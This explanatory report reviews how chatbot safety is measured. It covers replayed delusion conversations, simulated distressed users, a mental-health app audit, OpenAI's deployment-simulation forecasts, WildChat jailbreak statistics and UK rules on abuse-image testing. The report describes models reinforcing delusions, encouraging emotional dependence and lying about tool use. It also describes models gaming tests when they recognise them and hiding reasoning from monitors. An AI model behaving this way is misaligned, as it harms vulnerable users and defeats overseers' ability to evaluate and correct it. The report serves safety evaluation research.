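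The test keeps the person's own words, but the person can't react to the tested model. Suppose the original chatbot agreed that a user had received a divine message, and the tested model questions it. The test discards the tested model's reply, and the next extract continues as though the model had agreed. With a more careful model, the conversation might never have reached that point.

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose source the researchers knew, but when they ran it again, it showed delusion-related behaviour in 50% of replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. Some drop was inevitable, because the team had chosen extracts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt would often go better by chance. The original chatbot may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the transcripts don't contain. If so, the test underestimates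 how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

Longer context made some failures more common. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Across broader groups of behaviour, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of relationship-building, such as expressing romantic interest in the user, by about six percentage points and the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four. Each extra 100 messages also lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

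Privacy limited the use of this finding. The team used software to replace names and other identifiers, and eight researchers then checked the extracts by hand. The team withheld the longer versions because it couldn't do this reliably for them. As a result, other researchers can't examine the conversations that best show the effect of a long history.

The paper is inconsistent about access to the rest of the data. Its limitations section says the team released the code but not the evaluation data, while its ethics statement says a reviewed, anonymised subset is available under a data use agreement.

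Anonymisation may have affected the results too. The software sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual chats. A tested model could take such names as a sign that it was being tested and respond more carefully.

### Simulating delusions

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) studied similar behaviour without using private logs. They took 40 cases from news reports, court documents and people's own public accounts, and had a model recombine the cases' features into 30 personas. A simulated user played each persona in 16-turn conversations, becoming more distressed as each one went on.

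Each persona appeared in two versions. In one, the simulated user was distressed and held a delusional belief, for example that the AI was conscious. In the other, the user went through the same stages of distress without the delusion. Both versions began with the same messages, so the researchers could estimate how much the delusion itself changed the chatbot's behaviour.

The effect on some models was large. In the final and most dangerous stage, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of its replies, but in only 8.3% when the users were also delusional. Yet when asked to assess the user's distress before replying, the models identified it almost as often in both versions. This suggests that the models detected the distress but failed to act on it. The real logs can't support this conclusion because they contain no matching conversation in which the same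 person isn't delusional.

| | *DelusionEval* | *Lost in Delusion* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the user's messages | 18 real users | A language model playing 30 personas |
| Length | Up to 20 messages, plus earlier history in some experiments | 16 turns |
| Can the user react to the tested chatbot? | No | Yes |
| Matched conversations without delusion | No | Yes |
| Main privacy risk | Someone may recognise a user | Low, because the personas mix details from public cases |

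The two tests also give different impressions of the best models. In *Lost in Delusion*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6%. Differences other than simulation could explain the gap, because the tests covered different models, and *DelusionEval* counted a wider range of behaviour and used extracts from conversations that had already gone wrong. But a developer who saw only the *Lost in Delusion* result might conclude too soon that the problem was solved.

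Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated messages are stylised compared with real logs and that their 16-turn conversations are much shorter than those in published cases. How quickly the user's distress grew made almost no difference in their experiment, but it may matter in conversations that continue for weeks.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Developers can avoid inventing users by using production data, meaning conversations from the ordinary use of a deployed system. They can also use this data to forecast failures. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared production data from Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, with Ash's results on four published sets of test prompts.

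Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot should recognise risk and offer help. A separate detector reads the user's messages, and if it confirms a risk of suicide or self-harm, the app displays a banner with crisis resources.

The audit covered 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A judge model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. The detector had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the other 344, according to the counts for the two months, and found a real risk in 80. The chatbot itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts.

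The table compares these three failures with Ash's results on the test prompts.

| Measurement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Direct answers to 30 questions about suicide | 11.27% |
| Harmful answers to 10 prompts about self-harm and suicide | 0.4% |
| Harmful answers after the user added an innocent-sounding reason | 10.0% |
| Unsafe answers to plainly dangerous requests about self-harm and eating disorders | 0.05% |
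| Unsafe answers during repeated attempts to get around safeguards | About 0.1% |
| Audit: failures among the 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% |
| Audit: failures among all 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates were far higher on test prompts than in real use, but whether this holds depends on which rows one compares. The 11.27% rate is about 750 times the last figure, while two of the prompt sets gave lower rates than the 0.38% for flagged conversations.

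The largest figure counts direct answers, some of which may have been appropriate, so it also isn't really a failure rate. Clinicians had sorted the questions by risk, and the less risky ones included requests for statistics and for ways to help a friend. Ash gave about 338 direct answers in 3,000 attempts, and only one was to a question in the two most dangerous categories.

The prompts and the audit also tested different systems. The researchers sent the prompts to the conversational model alone, without the detector or the banner. In the audit, a conversation counted as a failure only if neither the model nor the banner provided crisis resources. Even if every user had typed the test prompts word for word, the complete system could have had fewer failures than the model alone.

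The definition of failure also changed. The prompts tested whether the model gave information it should have withheld, while the audit checked whether the model gave crisis resources to someone at risk. A reply that contained both dangerous information and a hotline number would fail the first test and pass the second.

The denominators differ just as much. The prompt tests used only questions chosen to be difficult, but most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm, and including them makes the failure rate tiny. Even among the 800 flagged conversations, the psychologists found no risk in 264. If all 456 that the detector caught were genuine, 536 conversations involved a real risk, and the failure rate among them was 0.56%. Among the 80 that the detector missed, where the chatbot was the only safeguard, it was 3.75%.

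The audit could also have missed failures, since nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If one in 1,000 of those contained a risk that Ash ignored, the total would be about 22 failures instead of three. The rules for flagging were also stricter in December, when the judge had to flag a conversation in at least three of its four readings. In September one was enough, and all three failures came from September. For these reasons, Stamatis and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound.

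Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which benefits if Ash looks safe, and the company's staff helped choose what to count as a failure. The counts may still be right, and psychologists checked the cases they received. People who use a mental health app and agree to share their conversations may also differ from people who turn to a general chatbot in a crisis.

The audit's examples may be its most useful evidence about simulation. One user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting, and later used it without explanation. The detector missed these messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A simulated user would probably have used such a code only if the persona's writer had thought of it first.

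Measuring what is lost by using simulated users would take a different experiment. Researchers would test one complete system, including its safeguards, with real and simulated users in similar situations, and count the same types of failures in conversations of similar risk. VERA-MH's judge can already score both existing and simulated transcripts, so a company could start with its existing conversations if the users had agreed.

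## Predicting harm in deployment from real, public and written prompts

The audit of Ash counted failures after people had used the chatbot, but developers would rather know how often a new model will fail before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to forecast this by reusing people's conversations with an older model.

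### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with the old model.
2. The researchers pick users' messages at random from these conversations. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. A language model searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grader, also a language model, then checks every reply for the known kinds, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.
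5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asks the old model about insomnia and writes in their third message that they no longer see the point of anything. If the researchers pick that message, the new model receives all three messages and the old model's first two replies, then answers the third message. If 4 in 100,000 replies generated this way give unsafe help with self-harm, the researchers forecast the same rate in deployment.

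Unlike *DelusionEval*, Williams and colleagues sample at random, so they can read the result as a rate for ordinary use. The user still can't react to the new reply, but simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

Users' reactions can reveal failures that a grader would otherwise miss. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, found that conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained of losing all their data. Prompts written for a test don't include the user's reaction to the model's answer, and neither do conversations cut off at the user's message.

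The forecasting study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and temporary chats, which ChatGPT offers as a more private option. The data therefore lacks the sensitive conversations that people chose to have in temporary chats.

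The forecasts also predict what the grader will flag, which may differ from what harms people. If the grader misses veiled references to suicide before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

### Measuring a forecast's error

Most of the harms are so rare that subtracting one rate from another is uninformative. A forecast of 1 per 100,000 when the true rate is 5 is a serious mistake, while 301 instead of 305 hardly matters, yet the difference is 4 in both cases. Williams and colleagues divide instead:

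Multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of half or double the true rate scores 2. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the simulation predicted 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000. The rate after release was 39.0, so the error was 39.0 / 25.1, or about 1.6. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add half a case to every count, so zero cases in 200,000 replies counts as 0.25 per 100,000.

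OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If a harm actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7.

### Whether a harm will become more or less common

Before a release, a developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether the new model will be worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict this for nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with self-harm, across three releases. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real users' prompts that had caused earlier models to fail.

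In 13 of 27 cases, the rate of a harm changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The extremism category accounts for part of the gap between 12 and seven. No model failed on any of the Challenging Prompts about extremism, so that test gave a tie at zero for every release, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation still did better, but this comparison rests on only ten cases from three releases.

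Testing a model on prompts chosen because they once caused failures can be misleading, since these prompts are so unlike ordinary use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in real use such failures fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A model can get worse at the hardest requests while getting better at common ones, and the common ones will mostly determine the overall rate.

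Both sets of prompts came from real users, so the result is evidence that random samples predict harm better than hand-picked ones, not that real prompts predict it better than synthetic ones.

### Whether simulation beats assuming no change

The researchers also compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviours, which included forms of dishonesty and unhealthy relationships with users as well as the disallowed content. The table shows seven of them, with rates per 100,000 replies.

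| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate | Error of simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
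| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation came closer than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold. That comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those cases, and a developer can't know beforehand which cases they will be.

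For the three behaviours most relevant to people in distress (self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence), assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the simulation each time. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the simulation helped. Neither forecast predicted that encouragement of emotional dependence would become about 2.5 times as common. The simulation may have missed this because the old model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, and its relationship with the user may have differed from the one the new model would have formed.

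The GPT-5.4 results deserve more trust than the others because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. But they had improved the method after the model's release, so these were not quite predictions made in advance. They also found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Once they corrected it, the simulation led on six of the nine harms instead of eight.

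### The largest miss and the rarest harms

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it to the user as a search. The simulation's forecast for this behavior was about 21 times too low.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. Since the model and conversations matched real use, any remaining differences had to come from the artificial setting, such as tools that behaved differently. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. A test that uses real conversations can therefore still be unrealistic if the software around the model differs from real use. The researchers say they have since fixed the main suspected fault.

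Tool output is hard to simulate because it depends on files and websites that keep changing. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' output. Another model then saw a real and a simulated ending to each session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistakenly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool outputs and read-only versions of network services. The simulated output became convincing by relying heavily on real records, which would be a serious drawback if anyone wanted to publish it.

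The method also can't reliably detect very rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore still relies on red-teaming for such harms, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation as one tool alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

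### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't normally use OpenAI's private conversations. The obvious alternative is WildChat, the public collection that Pham and colleagues used to link anonymous chats to known users. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe building it by offering free access to chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Users didn't need an account, but before they could start, they had to accept an agreement on collecting and sharing their data, then confirm a second message.

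The dataset contained about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages. The researchers also replaced each internet address with a code, but they note that someone could use the codes to link conversations by the same user.

The volunteers were not typical of today's ChatGPT users. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for creative writing and only 7% were for coding. People who knew that strangers would read their chats may also have avoided subjects such as their own mental health.

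Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error for three GPT-5 models was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent production data. For a harm that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a 2.44-fold error means a forecast of about 4 or 24. The WildChat simulation was right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

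Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The average hides a wide spread in their results. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the true rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to decide whether a model meets a strict limit.

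The forecasts were worst for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Researchers can learn little from such a collection about harms that develop over thousands of messages, as in the logs of people with delusions.

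Age is another likely cause of error, since the conversations were two to three years old. But WildChat and the production data also differ in their users, subjects and length, so the gap between 2.44 and 1.75 can't be attributed to age alone.

### Real and written attacks

Collections of written prompts can leave out abuse almost entirely. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation software on WildChat and five other collections used to train or study chatbots.

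| Collection | Who wrote the users' messages | Messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who chose to share their chats | 0.16% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a public chatbot service | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free, anonymous chatbot | 6.05% |

A filter test that used only the first two collections would include almost no abuse. But the low rate for ShareGPT shows that real messages can contain just as little abuse if people choose which ones to share. The software labelled 89% of WildChat's toxic messages as sexual, so even WildChat may contain few examples of other kinds of abuse.

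These written collections were meant to teach chatbots to be helpful, so they can't show how well a red-teamer imitates a real attacker. WildChat offers some evidence, because many of its users tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards by pasting in prompts already circulating online. In that dataset, 531 users sent a prompt known as "Do Anything Now" 2,337 times, and 211 users sent another, "Narotica", 3,903 times.

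The success of these prompts varied widely. Moderation software flagged the chatbot's reply in 16% of attempts with "Do Anything Now" and 71% with the less common "JailMommy". A red-team corpus that includes each attack once gives both prompts equal weight, which is sensible for finding weaknesses. Estimating how often attacks succeed in real use also requires counting how often each prompt was used. The WildChat prompts are also old, and a developer who tests only against famous attacks from 2023 will miss newer ones.

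Developers can combine the two approaches by writing new tests based on real failures. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and wrote tests based on those incidents. The company found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. This supports basing written tests on real incidents, but it doesn't show how tests written without them would have performed.

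Sheahan and Carroll made the closest comparison between real and fully synthetic prompts. They had models from four companies answer 10,000 real prompts from WildChat and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned, meaning the model behaved in a way its developers should not want. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets of results, Spearman's rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

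Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations for why such different tests agree. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or common faults, such as making things up, may largely determine Petri's overall score. The models also came out at different times, so if newer ones generally do better on both tests, release dates alone could produce much of the agreement. The matching rankings also do not show how often any of the models would cause harm in real use.

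None of these comparisons changes only whether the prompts are real:

| Source of prompts | Who wrote the user's messages | How the prompts were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recent production data | ChatGPT users | At random |
| Challenging Prompts | ChatGPT users | Earlier models had failed on them |
| WildChat | Volunteers in 2023 and 2024 | At random |
| Petri | A language model | To provoke serious misbehaviour |

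The sources differ in topic and difficulty, and some in age, any of which could explain a difference in results. A developer with access to production data could isolate the effect of rewriting by having the same model answer the original and rewritten versions of each conversation. If the failure rate fell after rewriting, topic and age couldn't be the reason. Doing the same with real attacks would show whether rewriting also makes them less effective.

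### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise a synthetic conversation as a test, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently from how it would with a real user, the conversation can give the wrong result even when its subject, label and difficulty are right.

Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each complete transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested, and for any thoughts about how people might check or score its work. The table includes tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, and for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

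| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test | Model wrote that its alignment was being tested | Model wrote about checks or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

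In each of the six groups of conventional tests, including two not shown here, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests, but it could hardly distinguish simulated deployment from real use.

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file. None of the six groups consisted of conversations with a simulated person in distress, so the figures don't measure how often a model would recognise a test such as VERA-MH. A chatbot may also miss signs of a test while answering, even if a detector finds them when asked directly. On the mathematics exam, the detector was right almost every time, but the model rarely wrote about checks or scoring.

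The comparison also does not show whether anonymisation lets a model recognise that it is being tested, as the formal names inserted into *DelusionEval* might. Software had removed identifying details from both the real and the simulated conversations, so any oddities it introduced would have appeared in both.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes moving them in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may therefore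 affect its behaviour more than knowing that it is being tested.

Other results fit the more familiar worry that models behave better when they think someone is checking. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content made it misbehave more and mention less often that it was being tested. Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this quick experiment tentative.

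A test that works on one model may give misleading results on the next. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones. Developers who reuse a synthetic test need to check whether each new model recognises it as a test.

That check may become harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working.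 The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The news report adds that recent models were better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, and that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

Two of the three measures in the table depend on that written reasoning. If a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, those two rates could fall to zero without the test becoming any more realistic. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids this problem but again requires records of real use.

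## How companies, researchers and lawmakers handle sensitive records

Usually only the company that runs a chatbot has its users' conversations. Crisis services, charities and police forces hold other records that safety researchers would like to use. These organizations can share what they learn in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who can read the real records | What outsiders can check | What the people recorded have usually agreed to |
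|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes only totals | Its own staff and software | Whether the totals are consistent | A general setting on data use |
| Vetted access | Approved researchers | Individual records, under a contract | Research use |
| Public donation | Anyone | Everything released | Publication |
| Outsiders send their code to the data | The holder | The scores that the holder sends back | Often only the original collection |
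| Researchers publish code without data | The original researchers | The method, but not the result | One study |
| Researchers publish stand-ins | Whoever made the stand-ins | The stand-ins, but not how well they match the records | Often nothing specific |

### Records that stay inside the company

OpenAI publishes only totals from its deployment simulations, which replay ChatGPT conversations to a new model. Readers can recalculate the published errors, but they can't check whether a reply the grader counted as hateful really was hateful. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations by OpenAI's own staff or from the coding tool Codex, and anything sent through the interface that other companies use to build products.

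OpenAI obtains consent to use conversations to improve its models through a setting that is on by default for personal accounts. The same setting covers a message about suicide and a request for a recipe. To exclude a single conversation, a user must remember to open a temporary chat before typing.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, as in real use, so an outsider could have discovered it. Outsiders normally can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where intent matters more.

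The WildChat data was less reliable for comparing models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models on each kind of misbehaviour, the rankings based on WildChat and the real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this check because it depends on the company's private rates. Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies test public datasets, collected with consent, against their own data and report how well the two match. This would make public datasets more useful, although outsiders would still have to trust the company's comparison.

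Anthropic built Clio, which Tamkin and others described in 2024, to study how people use Claude without having analysts read individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system then drops groups with too few people and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts might learn that many users ask about insomnia, but they could miss a rare kind of crisis because its group was too small to keep, just as rare combinations disappeared from the trafficking data.

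Anthropic also tests models on conversations that users have sent through its feedback button. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025) as an earlier use of *DelusionEval*'s replay method. Clicking a button is a more deliberate choice than leaving a setting on. But someone who reports a bad answer during a crisis may expect the company to fix it, without realising that it will also use their messages to test later models. The sample also leaves out people who were too distressed to send feedback, or who liked a harmful answer and saw nothing to report.

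### Donated conversations and the limits of consent

*DelusionEval* uses donated conversations and has several levels of access, from public code to conversation histories that stay private. Someone with only the code can check the scoring rules and run them on other conversations, but can't tell whether the judge model scored the original ones correctly.

Researchers can use an agreement with approved readers to set rules and respond to misuse, but they can't undo the harm to privacy if a reader recognises someone. Each participant contributed between 3 and 99 of the selected extracts, so a reader may learn far more about some people than others. Donors can't consent on behalf of other people they wrote about, such as a sister or therapist. When a relative supplied the conversations, the user may not have consented either.

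Formal consent may not prevent objections to sharing sensitive records. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a US charity that supports people by text message, had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had created to sell customer service software. Users had accepted terms that mentioned data sharing, but critics said that people seeking help in a crisis could not meaningfully agree to long legal terms. The charity ended the arrangement within days. Better anonymisation would not have satisfied the critics, because they objected to the commercial use as well as to the risk of identification.

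### Sending code to the data

Researchers can also send a program to the organisation that holds the records and receive only the results. Valois, Macedo and others did this in a 2024 study of child sexual abuse imagery. They trained a model on ordinary photographs to recognise types of room, which can help investigators sort images. Brazil's Federal Police then tested it on real abuse images. The researchers reported that the features of standard photo collections differed notably from those of the real images.

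The holder still has to inspect the program because the code could copy a record into its output or encode it in a list of scores. Returning only a few totals reduces this risk but makes a detector's mistakes harder to understand. A developer who learns that the detector missed 12% of a police collection can't look at the missed cases to find out why.

Companies can also use synthetic data internally. In 2024, Google researchers described how to train classifiers, including ones for content safety, on text generated by a model fine-tuned with differential privacy. Engineers can then build the classifier without reading users' messages. Outsiders benefit only if the company also publishes the synthetic text, the privacy setting and a comparison with real records.

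### Abuse images and hash matching

For most sensitive records, developers can decide whether real data is worth the risk, but most are not allowed to hold child sexual abuse imagery at all. A synthetic replacement can be just as illegal. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* uses a definition of abuse images from older laws that includes "pseudo-photographs", meaning artificial images that look like photographs, as well as some images that don't look real.

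Hash matching lets companies search for known abuse images without holding a collection of them. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The hashes used for this purpose stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. An organisation that may lawfully examine abuse images calculates their hashes and shares the list. A platform then hashes each upload and looks for a match. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that assesses reports of abuse images and works to have them removed, offers this to small businesses through *Image Intercept*.

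Developers can test how well the matching software recognizes altered copies by cropping or compressing harmless pictures and checking whether their hashes still match. This test can't measure how many abuse images in circulation are missing from the list, and even good hash-matching software will not find a new image.

Authorised bodies can also check suspected images for researchers. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University examined LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion links to images, which developers had used to train image generators. Thiel used hash matching and software that finds similar images, and passed suspected material to outside organisations instead of viewing it. The search found more than 3,200 suspected entries, and the organisations confirmed at least 1,008. The dataset may have contained more, because some links no longer worked and the method relied heavily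 on known images.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, finalised rules on 16 November 2026 that require large platforms to detect abuse images nobody has seen or hashed before, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The requirement covers only content that users share publicly and takes effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* adds that Ofcom is also extending hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. Platforms will need classifiers to detect new images, but most developers can't lawfully hold the best images for training and testing them.

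### What proxy tasks can't establish

A proxy task measures a related ability on lawful material. For example, developers might test whether one program recognises nudity in pictures of adults and whether another can tell children from adults in ordinary photographs. A platform could then use the two programs together to flag images that appear to contain both nudity and a child.

If each program catches 95% of the relevant cases in its own lawful test, together they would catch between 90% and 95% of images that contain what both programs look for, depending on how often they fail on the same image. This estimate assumes that the programs work as well on real abuse images, which the proxy tests can't establish. Poor lighting, unusual angles or partly hidden faces could make both programs fail on the same image. Only a test on real images, run by someone legally allowed to hold them, can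 measure the actual rate.

Proxies have a similar weakness for testing image generators. A tester can check whether a service blocks a request before it creates a picture, but learns little from this about what the underlying model could produce without the block. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Testers can also check separately whether a model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, but testers can't tell from these results whether it does.

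Ofcom's guidance on encrypted chats lets platforms use another kind of proxy. They may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that appear in a British police report. Ofcom acknowledges that such enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A group's name is weak evidence of what each member has shared, and a group with an innocent name could go undetected.

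### The UK's provision for authorised testing

Testers may commit a crime if they get a model to produce a child abuse image. A minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" for such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers promised powers to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests. IWF figures in the same announcement show that reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

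The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. These included section 111, the testing provision, but it doesn't yet protect anyone. It lets the government create defences through further regulations and then authorise particular people to test. The government doesn't appear to have made any such regulations by early December 2026, so developers can't assume that testing is now legal.

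The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, make breaching them a crime punishable by a fine, and charge testers fees. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that an expert group will work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting the researchers, who may find the work distressing. Authorised testers need this support because they may have to look at what the model produces.

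The power also extends beyond images of children. A letter from the Home Office minister David Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), lists extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The final Act includes the offence of possessing advice on how to abuse children, which can apply to text. It might therefore be illegal to keep a red-team corpus that contains a chatbot's answer to a request for such advice. Under the Act's new Scottish version of that offence, which is not yet in force, people have a defence if they prove they had a legitimate reason to possess the material.

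The defence in Section 111 covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material or was built to do so. It doesn't obviously cover collecting abuse images to train a detector. The defence could therefore make image generators safer without giving the makers of detectors the data that Ofcom's new rules will make more valuable.

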